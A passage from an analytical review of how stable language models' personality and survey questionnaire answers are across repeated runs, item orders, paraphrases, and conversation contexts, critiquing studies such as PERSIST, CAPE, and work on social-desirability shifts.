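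Commercial providers do not guarantee identical outputs. Anthropic warns developers that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes the seed as a best effort, with outputs "mostly" identical when the seed, the settings and a code for the server configuration all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that one OpenAI interface marks the seed as deprecated and another has no such setting. Anyone testing these models should expect some variation from the server and measure it.

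### One digit or a long chain of reasoning

When a questionnaire answer is a single digit, rounding errors can change it at only one point, and the leading scores are usually too far apart for that to happen. In the earlier example, answer 4 had a probability of 0.80 and answer 5 a probability of 0.15. Their raw scores differ by ln(0.80/0.15), or 1.67, which is more than 13 rounding steps of 0.125. Errors can build up over the layers of a model, but an error of that size is unlikely. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, their raw scores differ by only 0.04, less than one step, and rounding can easily reverse their order.

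A longer reply is more likely to change between runs because it has more tokens that can flip. Suppose, for illustration, that each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping. A one-digit reply then changes in 0.01% of runs. A single reply with 44 digits changes in about 0.4%, and the model writes every later answer with the changed digit already in the text. A 5,000-token chain of reasoning changes in about 39%. Many of these changes won't affect the final answer, as the MATH500 results suggest, but a model that reasons about each item can't be expected to repeat itself exactly at temperature 0.

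When a digit flips, the effect on the profile is small. Suppose that one nearly tied item in a BFI-2 trait flips by one step in half of the runs. At most half of the runs can then match the most common profile, but the flips add only 0.25 to the variance of the summed score. In the 100-run study of four models, the variance between the models' mean extraversion scores was 21.2, about 85 times as much, so the flips would hardly affect a comparison between those models.

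### Decision models and 99 different answer sheets

The audit *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports both the number of distinct answer sheets and the amount of variation in them. It covers *decision models*, language models that return a probability for each point of a rating scale and write no text. Providers began offering them through a common API in September and October 2026. The API has no temperature or seed setting, and the models don't draw tokens at random as language models usually do.

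In the audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 14 of these models a 68-item workplace survey in Lithuanian. Each model answered as 100 real employees, using eleven facts about each person, such as age, education and position. The researchers then sent the first 20 profiles again unchanged. Six models returned exactly the same probabilities, and four returned probabilities that differed only in the second decimal place. The other four varied more, although 89% to 95% of their answers, rounded to the nearest scale point, were the same both times. Even at 95%, three or four of the 68 answers change between runs.

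They also sent each model 100 identical requests with no profile. Jev 1.13 returned 99 different sets of rounded answers, and Solar Decide Flash returned 100. Jev was much more stable relative to the differences between respondents, even though these counts are nearly equal. The variance across its repeated answers was only 0.02 of the variance between its answers for different respondents, compared with 0.52 for Solar Decide Flash. In standard deviations, the noise was about 14% of the spread between respondents for Jev and about 72% for Solar Decide Flash.

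Rounding helps explain how small variations can produce 99 different sheets. If the expected answer to an item moves from 3.49 to 3.51, the rounded answer moves from 3 to 4. With 68 items, a few are likely to be near a rounding boundary, and one changed answer is enough to make a new sheet. The number of different sheets also grows with the length of the questionnaire, even if the answers to each item are just as steady. The variance ratio doesn't have this problem, and it is directly relevant to whether the scores can distinguish respondents.

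The ratio depends on which difference the researcher wants to detect. Jev's scores moved by an average of 0.33 human standard deviations when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed the education level in the profiles, but by only 0.01 when they changed the gender. Noise that is negligible for the education comparison could hide the gender difference in a small sample.

Exact repetition does not guarantee good answers. All six models whose answers repeated exactly were worse at predicting people's responses than the answer frequencies of other respondents were. Very low noise can also distort an analysis. One common effect size, the paired d, divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across respondents. For the education change, its median was 1.06 for the decision models and 0.68 for 37 text-writing models, although the decision models' scores had moved less, by 0.22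 human standard deviations compared with 0.32. The decision models had the higher paired d because they shifted nearly every respondent by the same amount, which made the divisor small. Lin lists a related problem, inflated significance from low response variance, among the common failures in this research. Dividing by the human standard deviation, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend, prevents a model's low variability from inflating the effect size.

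## Two hundred and fifty reordered runs in the PERSIST study

Sampling and server arithmetic can change a model's answers even when every request is the same. The PERSIST study suppressed most of that variation and changed the requests instead. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questionnaires in 250 random orders and collected over two million answers across all their experiments. They concluded that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behavior. The paper appeared in the AAAI 2026 proceedings. Its measurements are useful, but most of them show how far an answer depends on the questions that came before it, and they provide little evidence of whether a model would repeat its answer to an identical request.

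### Questionnaires, models and runs

The study used the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad (SD3), which has 27 items on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated each statement from 1 to 5. The prompt asked for a single digit, told the model to guess if unsure, and added "Don't overthink it." The software presented the items one at a time and normally kept the earlier items and answers in the context.

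| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Item order | 250 random orders | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 100 rewordings of each item | 0 |
| Adapted items | Statements rewritten to suit a language model, in random orders | 0 |
| Persona | Role descriptions in the prompt, with items in random orders | 0 |
| Reasoning | Reasoning on or off, or more or less of it, with items in random orders | 0.6 |

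The abstract reports 25 open models, but the methods section lists 29 models, 27 of them open. It lists six of the 29 as used only in the reasoning experiment: two from DeepSeek, two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI and two Claude models. That leaves 23 for the other experiments, which matches the numbers in the size comparisons. Only four of the 23 have 50 billion parameters or more: Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B.

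The Claude models had 70 runs instead of 250, which is a minor weakness. For roughly bell-shaped scores, a standard deviation estimated from n runs has a standard error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)) of its value, or 9% with 70 runs and 4% with 250.

### What a standard deviation of 0.3 looks like

For each item, Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the answers across runs. They report that even models with over 400 billion parameters have standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. According to the methods section, Llama 3.1 405B is the only model that large outside the reasoning experiment, but a chart legend also lists DeepSeek-V3 in the size comparison, so the claim depends on one or two models.

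An average standard deviation of 0.3 across the items can come from very different patterns of answers, as these invented cases show:

| Answers across runs | Average standard deviation | Chance that two runs agree on an item |
|---|---|---|
| Every item gets 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in 10% | 0.30 | 82% |
| 60% of items split evenly between 4 and 5, and the rest never change | 0.30 | 70% |
| Every item gets 5 in 99% of runs and 2 in 1% | 0.30 | 98% |

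Tosato and colleagues warn that responses two or three standard deviations from the mean could appear as sudden shifts in behavior. In the top row, the mean is 4.1, so an answer of 5 is three standard deviations away, but it is the smallest change the scale allows and happens in one run in ten. The bottom row is much closer to such a shift, since the model almost always agrees strongly and occasionally disagrees. Both rows have the same standard deviation, so supporting the warning requires evidence about the size of the jumps.

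The study also leaves open whether models are less consistent than people. The paper says humans keep "relatively stable self-representations across contexts", but the study did not give people reordered questionnaires, and the human ranges in its charts show how much people differ from one another. According to the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people in one sample gave the same answer to duplicate personality items about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for a Qwen model and 99% for a Gemma model. The agreement rates in the table above fall on both sides of 73%, so a standard deviation of 0.3 could mean more or less consistency than people show.

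If the eight extraversion items each had a standard deviation of 0.3 and varied independently, the trait average would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. But these items share a conversation, and an early answer could push several later ones in the same direction. If they all moved together, the trait average would have a standard deviation of 0.3.

### Larger models and more extreme scores

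Answers varied less in larger models, a correlation significant at p < 0.001. Larger models also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that these more extreme scores may reduce the variation in their answers through a ceiling effect.

Arithmetic supports their caution, because an item's mean limits its standard deviation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of an item with mean m cannot exceed √((m − 1)(5 − m)), which is 2 at a mean of 3 but about 0.62 at a mean of 4.9. If a model only ever answers 4 or 5, the standard deviation is 0.5 at a mean of 4.5 and 0.3 at a mean of 4.9. Training that makes a model describe itself as more agreeable would therefore lower the spread even if reordering affected the model just as much. To separate the two effects, the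 researchers could compare large and small models on items where the models have similar means.

*Personality at Scale* (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, gives another reason to doubt a simple effect of size. It used 100 random orders at temperature 0 and also found that larger models gave steadier answers in the role of a helpful assistant. But when the prompt described a person with depression, the variance of the neuroticism score fell with size and then rose. For a schizophrenia role, it jumped at around 32 billion parameters.

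### Paraphrases, adapted items and personas

Replacing reordering with paraphrasing did not significantly change the spread in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters (p = 0.244). In the four larger models, paraphrasing produced more spread than reordering (p < 0.01). That p-value can't come from treating the four models as independent cases. The study uses a signed-rank test for its other paired comparisons, and with four cases the smallest two-sided p that test can give is 2/2⁴ = 0.125. The test must have counted individual items, so it provides evidence about these four models but very little about large models in general.

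The wording of the paraphrases also needs checking. Qwen3-235B, which is also one of the four large models, wrote them. Two of the researchers reviewed and improved the text, but small differences in strength are hard to avoid. If "can be tense" became "is often tense", for example, a lower rating would be reasonable because the statement is stronger, but it would count as instability.

The adapted items tested whether the models vary because human questionnaires ask about things that don't apply to them. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", and a statement about being willing to say anything for personal gain became one about putting a goal ahead of truth. The spread did not change significantly (p = 0.286). However, at least 15 of the 71 statements are identical in the two versions, including "Is talkative" and "Most people can be manipulated", which would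 dilute any improvement. The result is decent evidence against human-specific content as the main cause, but it doesn't test the format, because the adapted version kept the five-point scale, the single-digit reply and the running conversation.

The PERSIST abstract states that "misaligned personas" have significantly higher variability than the assistant. The detailed results support this for the schizophrenia persona but not for the antisocial persona, where the change was not significant (p = 0.260). The Buddhist monk and teacher personas both reduced variability (p = 0.005 and p = 0.021).

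Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may be a marker of misalignment. The antisocial persona tests this idea better than the schizophrenia persona because it scored high on traits such as manipulation and callousness, but its results do not clearly support the idea. A model playing a person with schizophrenia may also give erratic answers because its instructions call for them.

### More spread and lower perplexity with reasoning

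Answers varied more when Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude reasoned first, and the spread in GPT-OSS grew with the amount of reasoning. *Perplexity*, which the study defines as 1 divided by the probability of the response, fell in GPT-OSS and Qwen3 and did not change significantly in DeepSeek. Perplexity is 1 when the response was certain and 1.25 when its probability was 0.80.

Tosato and colleagues call this combination paradoxical. It is easier to understand if we divide the variance of an answer into two parts:

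Var(answer) = average variance given the reasoning + variance of the average answer between chains of reasoning

If perplexity measures the model's certainty about the final digit, it reflects only the variance that remains after the reasoning has been written. Suppose that a model without reasoning answers 4 with a probability of 0.90 and 5 with a probability of 0.10. The perplexity of its usual answer is 1.11, and the standard deviation of its answers is 0.30. Now suppose that the model reasons first, and that 70% of its chains of reasoning lead it to answer 4 with a probability of 0.99, while the other 30% lead it to answer 5 with the same probability. The perplexity falls to 1.01 because the model is more certain of its answer within each run, but the standard deviation rises to 0.46 because the answers vary more between runs.

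The same distinction explains why perplexity and standard deviation had a correlation of only 0.465 in the main experiments. A model could assign a probability near 1 to answer 4 after one set of questions and to answer 5 after another. Another model might give answer 4 a probability of only 0.55 in every order, with 4 still the most likely answer each time. The second model would have higher perplexity, even though its answer never changes.

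The reasoning experiment has a larger problem, because its spread combines random sampling with the effect of order. Every run used a temperature of 0.6 and a new item order. The models without reasoning also ran at 0.6, but they sampled only about one digit per answer, while the reasoning models sampled a whole chain of tokens. Any extra spread with reasoning may come from greater sensitivity to order or just from the additional sampling.

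Repeating each order several times would have separated these explanations. Here are some invented standard deviations, which combine by adding their squares:

| | Same order repeated | Effect of changing the order | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In this example, sampling accounts for the entire increase in the right-hand column, and reasoning has no effect on sensitivity to order. A study that recorded only that column would find that reasoning makes answers less stable. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are also separately trained models, so comparing them tests more than the presence of reasoning.

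### Prompt variance at temperature 0

In the other experiments, which ran at temperature 0, repeating one order 250 times would have produced nearly the same answers each time. Researchers commonly assume this, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, left Gemini 2.5 Flash out of its repeat test on that assumption. Almost all of the spread in PERSIST's main experiments must therefore be prompt variance.

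Tosato and colleagues note that reordering matters only if earlier answers stay in the context. If the software sent each item in a stateless call, every order would produce the same 71 requests. The abstract's phrase "question reordering alone" is therefore misleading, because reordering changed the text before each item, including the model's own earlier answers. The researchers also compared runs with and without this history. Including it increased the spread in small models but reduced it in the four large ones.

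PERSIST reports no runs with the order held fixed, so its results don't show how much of the spread came from reordering. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) includes such a control. In that study, Gemini answered a media survey as 1,144 simulated Koreans, three times in the standard order and again in random order. The largest difference between any two fixed-order passes was 2.8 percentage points. Random order produced five notable shifts, four of them larger than that. The fifth, on use of the metaverse, was statistically significant but no larger than the differences between fixed-order passes.

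The two kinds of variance can also interact. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a pair of yes-or-no questions that always received two "no" answers in one order. In the other order, both answers were "yes" 38.7% of the time. A researcher who repeated only the first order would find no variation and could conclude that the model's answers were fixed.

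*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a 2026 paper, says that different prompts can be treated as samples from one population only if every version measures the same thing, with the task, the answer format and the level of reasoning held constant. PERSIST's random orders meet this condition well. Its paraphrases meet it only if the rewording left the strength of each statement unchanged.

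### Earlier tests of option order and wording

Researchers already knew that questionnaire answers depend on details of the prompt. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested 17 models at temperature 0 on 693 questions from 39 questionnaires. Adding one space after a colon reduced Falcon-7B's share of usable answers from 100% to zero. When the researchers reversed the meaning of a statement, so that a consistent model should have switched its answer, ten of 15 models did about as well as random guessing or worse. Giving the models a persona lowered this consistency further, even when the prompt said only "You are a normal person".

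In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) tested the two questionnaires that PERSIST later used and compared them with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in particular situations, such as whether to invite friends on a walk. The table gives their average results for eight models; lower values are steadier.

| | Option-order sensitivity | Paraphrase sensitivity | Refusals, multiple choice |
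|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 62.0% | 22.9% | 30.8% |
| Big Five situations | 33.5% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| SD3 | 66.5% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Dark-trait situations | 28.2% | 16.8% | 0.0% |

Option order mattered roughly half as much in the situations. Some of this improvement may come from the situations having four options instead of five, which leaves fewer ways for an answer to change. Paraphrasing, however, affected the two Big Five tests about equally.

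The refusals are relevant to PERSIST too. Its prompt included an instruction to guess, and at most 0.35% of its runs contained an invalid answer. If a model would otherwise refuse to say whether it is "sometimes shy, inhibited", the digits it chooses between under that instruction may have nearly equal probabilities, so a change in the preceding text can easily change its answer.

### Response habits and traits

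The best recent evidence for blaming the format comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 300 Big Five items to 56 models, each item in a fresh context, and separated traits from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. They took a model's average raw answer to ordinary items, F, and to reverse-scored items, R. With 3 as the midpoint of the scale, the estimates are:

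trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

habit = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that averages 4.5 on ordinary items and 2.5 on reversed ones has a trait score of 4.0 and a habit of +0.5. One that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3.0 and a habit of +1.0. Across the five traits, this habit accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Larger open models had only slightly weaker habits, and none of the correlations between size and habit was significant. Commercial models were less biased than open ones but more biased than people on some traits.

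These figures describe differences between models, whereas PERSIST measured changes within each model. But they suggest a mechanism that PERSIST could have tested. If a run of early agreement made a model more likely to agree with later items, a balanced trait scale would cancel much of the effect. The nine Machiavellianism items are all keyed in the same direction, so the full effect would appear in that score. Estimating the tendency to agree separately in each of the 250 runs would show whether reordering changes the trait or only that tendency.

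### Architecture, format and training

A good reply to the argument about format is that users also phrase questions differently and ask them after different conversations. A tendency that changes with every such detail isn't much use for predicting behavior. People may also be less sensitive to order. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a study of attitudes to affordable housing, question order shifted the estimates from four models, while the shift in the human sample did not differ from zero. The study did not directly test whether models shifted more than people. Still, PERSIST is right to treat prompt variance as a practical problem.

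The paper's conclusion about architecture is much less convincing. The experiments did not compare architectures, and the spread fell as models got larger, which suggests that the instability can change within the same general design. To support the conclusion, the researchers would have to show that the instability persists when training and question format change, and adapting the items changed neither.

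Other studies have found that changing the training clearly affects stability. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. Across 200 sampled answers to each survey scenario, the instruction-tuned models varied less than both the base models and people.

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, report that *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller set of texts, cut the standard deviation of questionnaire answers by about 15% to 33%. They trained five models on essays labeled with the writers' Big Five traits, then tested the models at temperature 0 with three answer formats (numbers, phrases and letters). With the number format, for example, GPT-3.5's standard deviation fell from 1.80 to 1.23. The finding would be strong evidence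 that training can fix the instability if it were about repeated or reworded questions.

However, the spread in their results is measured across 32 assigned personalities, one for each combination of high and low on the five traits. A model that followed its instructions perfectly could answer 5 to a neuroticism item for 16 of these personalities and 1 for the other 16, for a standard deviation of 2. The original models had values between 1.52 and 1.91. The lower values after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the models distinguished the assigned personalities less well. The fine-tuned models did not match the assigned personalities any more accurately overall, and no version reproduced more than three of the 32 full profiles. The figures are labeled variances in the results table but standard deviations in the text. If they are variances, the standard deviation fell by only about 8% to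 18%.

Fine-tuning brought the results for the three formats closer together in three of the four models in the table, which is a better sign of robustness. GPT-3.5's figures ranged from 1.52 to 1.81 before training on the essays and from 1.23 to 1.30 afterwards. This is only indirect evidence that the format mattered less, because formats with similar spreads can still produce different answers.

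Fine-tuning can also make answers less stable. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on computer code and then had it answer the Big Five Inventory as 100 personas, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.1. Their measure of robustness fell by 77% after training on insecure code and by 57% after training on secure code. The architecture was the same, so the differences in stability came from the training.

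## Fresh context, one conversation, or the whole questionnaire at once

Reordering the items changed the answers in PERSIST because the earlier questions and the models' own replies stayed in the context. Researchers can choose whether to keep them there, and Kreutner and colleagues built three options into QSTN. In *single-item* mode, the program asks each question in a new context. In *sequential* mode, it asks the questions one at a time in a single conversation. In *battery* mode, it puts the whole questionnaire in one prompt, and the model answers it in one reply.

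Researchers don't always use these terms the same way. Shao and colleagues describe their items as "presented sequentially", but their requests are stateless, which makes them single-item in QSTN's terms.

### What the model has read at item 10

The tenth item of the Big Five Inventory is "Is curious about many different things." Suppose a model answered 4 to the first item, 2 to the second and 4 to the ninth. The table shows the text that precedes its tenth answer, with the instructions shortened, some items left out, and the model's earlier output in bold.

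| Mode | Text before the tenth answer |
|---|---|
| Single-item | Rate how much this statement applies to you, from 1 to 5. Is curious about many different things. |
| Sequential | Rate how much this statement applies to you, from 1 to 5. Is talkative. **4** Next statement: Tends to find fault with others. **2** … Next statement: Is relaxed, handles stress well. **4** Next statement: Is curious about many different things. |
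| Battery | Rate how much each statement applies to you, from 1 to 5. 1. Is talkative. 2. Tends to find fault with others. … 44. Is sophisticated in art, music, or literature. **1: 4, 2: 2, … 9: 4, 10:** |

In sequential and battery modes, the tenth answer can depend on the previous nine. One of those nine items, "Is original, comes up with new ideas", measures the same trait as the tenth. In battery mode, the model receives all 44 items before it answers any, so the tenth answer can also depend on the 34 items that follow. In sequential mode, the first request can be identical to a single-item request. PERSIST used the same prompt for both, so its two conditions differed only from the second item onwards.

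### CAPE's runs with and without history

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, asked seven models the same questions with and without the earlier exchanges in context. They used the 120-item Machine Personality Inventory, which has five answer options, from (A) "Very Accurate" to (E) "Very Inaccurate". For a baseline, they ran each model three times at temperature 0 with nothing changed. They then tried three versions of each of five features: the temperature, option wording, option order, instructions and item wording. The questions always came in the same order. The methods section describes three runs per version, but the caption of the results table describes one run per version, or three per feature.

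They calculated four measures of consistency. One is the total agreement rate, the percentage of items that get the same score in all three runs. Another is the Euclidean distance, which, despite its name, is the average gap in points between two runs on an item.

Trajectory consistency, the third measure, treats a run's 120 scores as a curve. The program smooths the curve over four items, subtracts the run's mean and divides by the run's standard deviation. It then fits a statistical model that puts a confidence band around each curve, and calculates the share of the bands' combined area that all three cover. OCEAN consistency does the same with the five trait scores, arranged in all 120 possible orders.

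Because it subtracts each run's mean, the OCEAN consistency measure captures the shape of a trait profile but misses changes in its level. If one run's trait scores were all exactly a point higher than another's, the two curves would coincide and the consistency would be perfect.

The agreement rate doesn't have this problem. The table gives it in percent, first without history and then with it.

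| Model | Nothing changed | Temperature | Option order | Instructions | Item wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87 → 92 | 41 → 72 | 12 → 59 | 26 → 21 | 72 → 60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84 → 93 | 71 → 90 | 45 → 91 | 53 → 33 | 54 → 85 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 100 → 100 | 90 → 93 | 37 → 41 | 46 → 66 | 58 → 65 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 100 → 100 | 72 → 68 | 24 → 43 | 26 → 33 | 28 → 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 → 100 | 40 → 24 | 8 → 26 | 39 → 17 | 55 → 51 |
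| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 → 100 | 88 → 94 | 33 → 36 | 13 → 77 | 47 → 73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 93 → 96 | 46 → 58 | 54 → 67 | 43 → 43 | 54 → 63 |

Across all 35 comparisons, including those for option wording, history raised the agreement rate in 26 and lowered it in eight. Three of the eight involve Llama-3.1-8B. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that this small model uses context poorly.

The trait profiles benefited much less. OCEAN consistency rose in 19 of the 35 comparisons and fell in 16. With Claude-3.5-Haiku it fell in all five comparisons, even though the agreement rate rose in four. The paper's claim that history improves consistency is therefore well supported for single answers but weakly for traits.

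History also changed the scores. Sandhan and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same items in the two settings. Among the four models they ranked, Gemini-1.5-Flash changed least, followed by Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two GPT models, whose agreement across option orders had improved most, also had the largest shifts in their trait profiles. Their answers became more consistent but produced a different profile, and averaging more runs in each setting would only make this difference clearer.

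### History in small and large models

In PERSIST, conversation history increased the spread of answers in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones. This comparison used paraphrased items, since reordering has no effect on items asked alone. Tosato and colleagues found a correlation of −0.512 between model size and the change in spread across the 23 models (p = 0.013). This correlation is better evidence than the result for the four large models, whose p-value below 0.001 must again come from counting items. CAPE's results for item wording fit the pattern, since history lowered agreement in Llama-3.1-8B and raised it in the two larger Llama models.

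Without conversation history, only the wording of the current item changes between runs. Including the history can add two more sources of variation, the wording of earlier items and the model's answers to them. History therefore makes answers steadier only if the steadying effect of the model's earlier answers outweighs this added variation.

In *Personality at Scale*, the earlier workshop paper, Tosato and colleagues gave models the Big Five Inventory both in batches of 11 items and one item at a time. Keeping the conversation history between batches made the scores vary more. When they asked one item at a time and kept the history, small models' answers varied a great deal, but large models' answers were steadier than without it.

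That reversal is probably measured against one of the batched conditions. When items are asked one at a time without history, reordering them causes almost no spread at temperature 0, so adding history could hardly reduce it. Results from separate batches do vary, because reordering changes which 11 items share a prompt.

### How one early answer affects a whole run

A language model that has a few answered items in its context tends to continue the pattern. This is *in-context learning*, in which examples in the prompt change the output while the weights stay the same. Sandhan and colleagues demonstrated it with GPT-3.5-Turbo by varying how many of the most recent question-and-answer pairs they kept in the context. The more pairs they kept, the closer the answers came to those given with the full history.

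They also replaced the models' earlier answers in the context with false ones. The models normally chose option (c), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", two or three times in 120 items. When every earlier answer was changed to (c), the two GPT models chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models partly rely on an intrinsic personality. The test can't establish that, because a model copying a letter and a model continuing a neutral character would both answer (c). False answers from a consistent extravert would be more informative, because the letter that fits the character would differ between ordinary and reverse-scored items. Only a model that followed the character would get both right.

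An early answer that pulls later ones along increases the spread of the trait score. For k items that each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ across runs:

Var(trait score) = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Suppose a model answers each of eight items with 4 half the time and 5 half the time. The trait score then has a standard deviation of 0.18 if the answers are independent, 0.31 if their correlation is 0.3, and 0.50 if the first answer decides the rest. Each item has a standard deviation of 0.50 in all three cases, so a measure calculated item by item, as in PERSIST, can't distinguish them. These correlations are between answers after reverse scoring, so repeating a digit has much less effect on a balanced scale than continuing to describe the same character.

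This dependence can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, is kρ/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] for k items with equal variances and a correlation of ρ between them. With eight items and a correlation of 0.3, alpha is 0.77, above the conventional threshold of 0.7. Here the items correlate only because early answers influence later ones, which makes answers consistent within each run even though they differ between runs.

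*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) reports data that fit this account. Four models each completed four health questionnaires, 100 times with each item in a separate call and 100 times with all items together. The standard deviation of the total score was larger with all items together in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire. For GPT-4o on the nine-item PHQ-9, which screens for depression, it rose from 1.41 to 3.48, a sixfold increase in variance. If the variance of each item had stayed the same, the average correlation between items would be about 0.64. But the mean score also fell, so the item variances may have changed.

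Sending each item in its own stateless request removes the dependence between answers, so their grouping into runs becomes arbitrary. Fifty runs of a 44-item questionnaire are then 50 independent answers to each of 44 items, and the spread of a trait score can be calculated from the item variances. Only the chance variation is independent, though, because instructions that push every answer upward still do so in every request.

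### More items at once and more desirable scores

Putting several items in one prompt can also shift the average score. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, with a new context for each batch. With more items per batch, GPT-4's scores moved toward the end people generally prefer on each scale.

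| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every other model tested moved in the same direction. When the number of items rose from 1 to 10, the average shift was 0.98 human standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Paraphrasing the items, randomizing their order and changing the temperature made little difference.

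Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognizing a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source with over 90% accuracy, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 it was completing a Big Five survey moved its answers to a single item about as much as showing it five items at once. This result is the strongest evidence for their explanation because GPT-4 saw no other items. But recognition doesn't determine the size of the shift, because Claude 3 recognized the test about as well as GPT-4 and shifted much less.

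Another part of the shift probably comes from a tendency to agree. When the researchers used negations to reverse all the items, the shift fell from about 1.2 to 0.54 human standard deviations.

The single-item scores in the table are also suspiciously close to the neutral midpoint of 3. They differ from it by 0.27 on average, compared with 1.08 at 20 items per prompt. GPT-4 may have chosen the neutral option for isolated statements because little in the prompt indicated that they applied to it, and taken a position once the prompt was clearly a questionnaire. Naming the survey would have the same effect, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from a bias toward socially desirable answers.

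O'Malley found shifts toward the desirable end in 14 of 16 combinations when the models saw all the items of a health questionnaire together. On the GAD-7, an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, GPT-4o mini's mean fell from 15.8 to 7.65. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o's score barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. O'Malley notes that a longer prompt may also lead to a more clinical tone or balance positive and negative items. The design can't separate these effects from recognition.

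O'Malley asked the models for the answers a random member of the public would give. Published population means for the GAD-7 are around 3. The models scored 13.0 to 15.8 when given the items separately and 7.6 to 10.1 when given the whole questionnaire. The whole-questionnaire answers were both more desirable and closer to the population mean, so it would be wrong to assume that separate items give the true score and that presenting them together distorts it.

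Other studies have found that models have the knowledge this bias would require. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models could recall questionnaire items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), models from OpenAI and Google rated how desirable 100 personality statements were, and their average ratings correlated at 0.993. As a remedy, the paper proposes making the model choose between statements of similar desirability. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), describes a similar pattern for values, where models avoid endorsing hedonism when asked directly but express it in response to indirect prompts.

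### Value scores after unrelated conversations

A conversation can also influence answers to a questionnaire when it contains none of the questionnaire's items. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had each of 21 models talk about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with a second copy of itself that played a human user. After three messages, they asked the 40 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures ten values such as tradition, power and benevolence. They asked each item separately after the same stored conversation, so the topic could influence an answer but other answers couldn't.

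Kovač and colleagues then ranked the ten values by score and correlated the rankings across topics, a measure called *ipsative stability*. Without an assigned character, the correlation was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, 0.73 for Qwen-72B, 0.47 for LLaMa-2-70b-chat and 0.17 for the base version of LLaMa-2-70b. In studies of people, the equivalent figures were 0.66 from age 10 to 12 and 0.59 from age 20 to 28. Kovač and colleagues point out that years of growing up are a much harder test than a change of topic. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is as stable as a person, but a score below people's is a clear sign of instability.

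These correlations all compare conversations on different topics. Without a second conversation on the same topic as a baseline, they don't show how much of the change came from the topic and how much from ordinary variation between conversations.

The models did worse when they played characters. *Rank-order stability* measures whether the same characters score higher than others on a value whatever the topic. For fictional characters, it reached only 0.43 in the best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. As conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to about 0.16. Ipsative stability stayed high, so each character kept a consistent order of values, but these orders became more alike across characters.

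### A default tendency or an artificial situation

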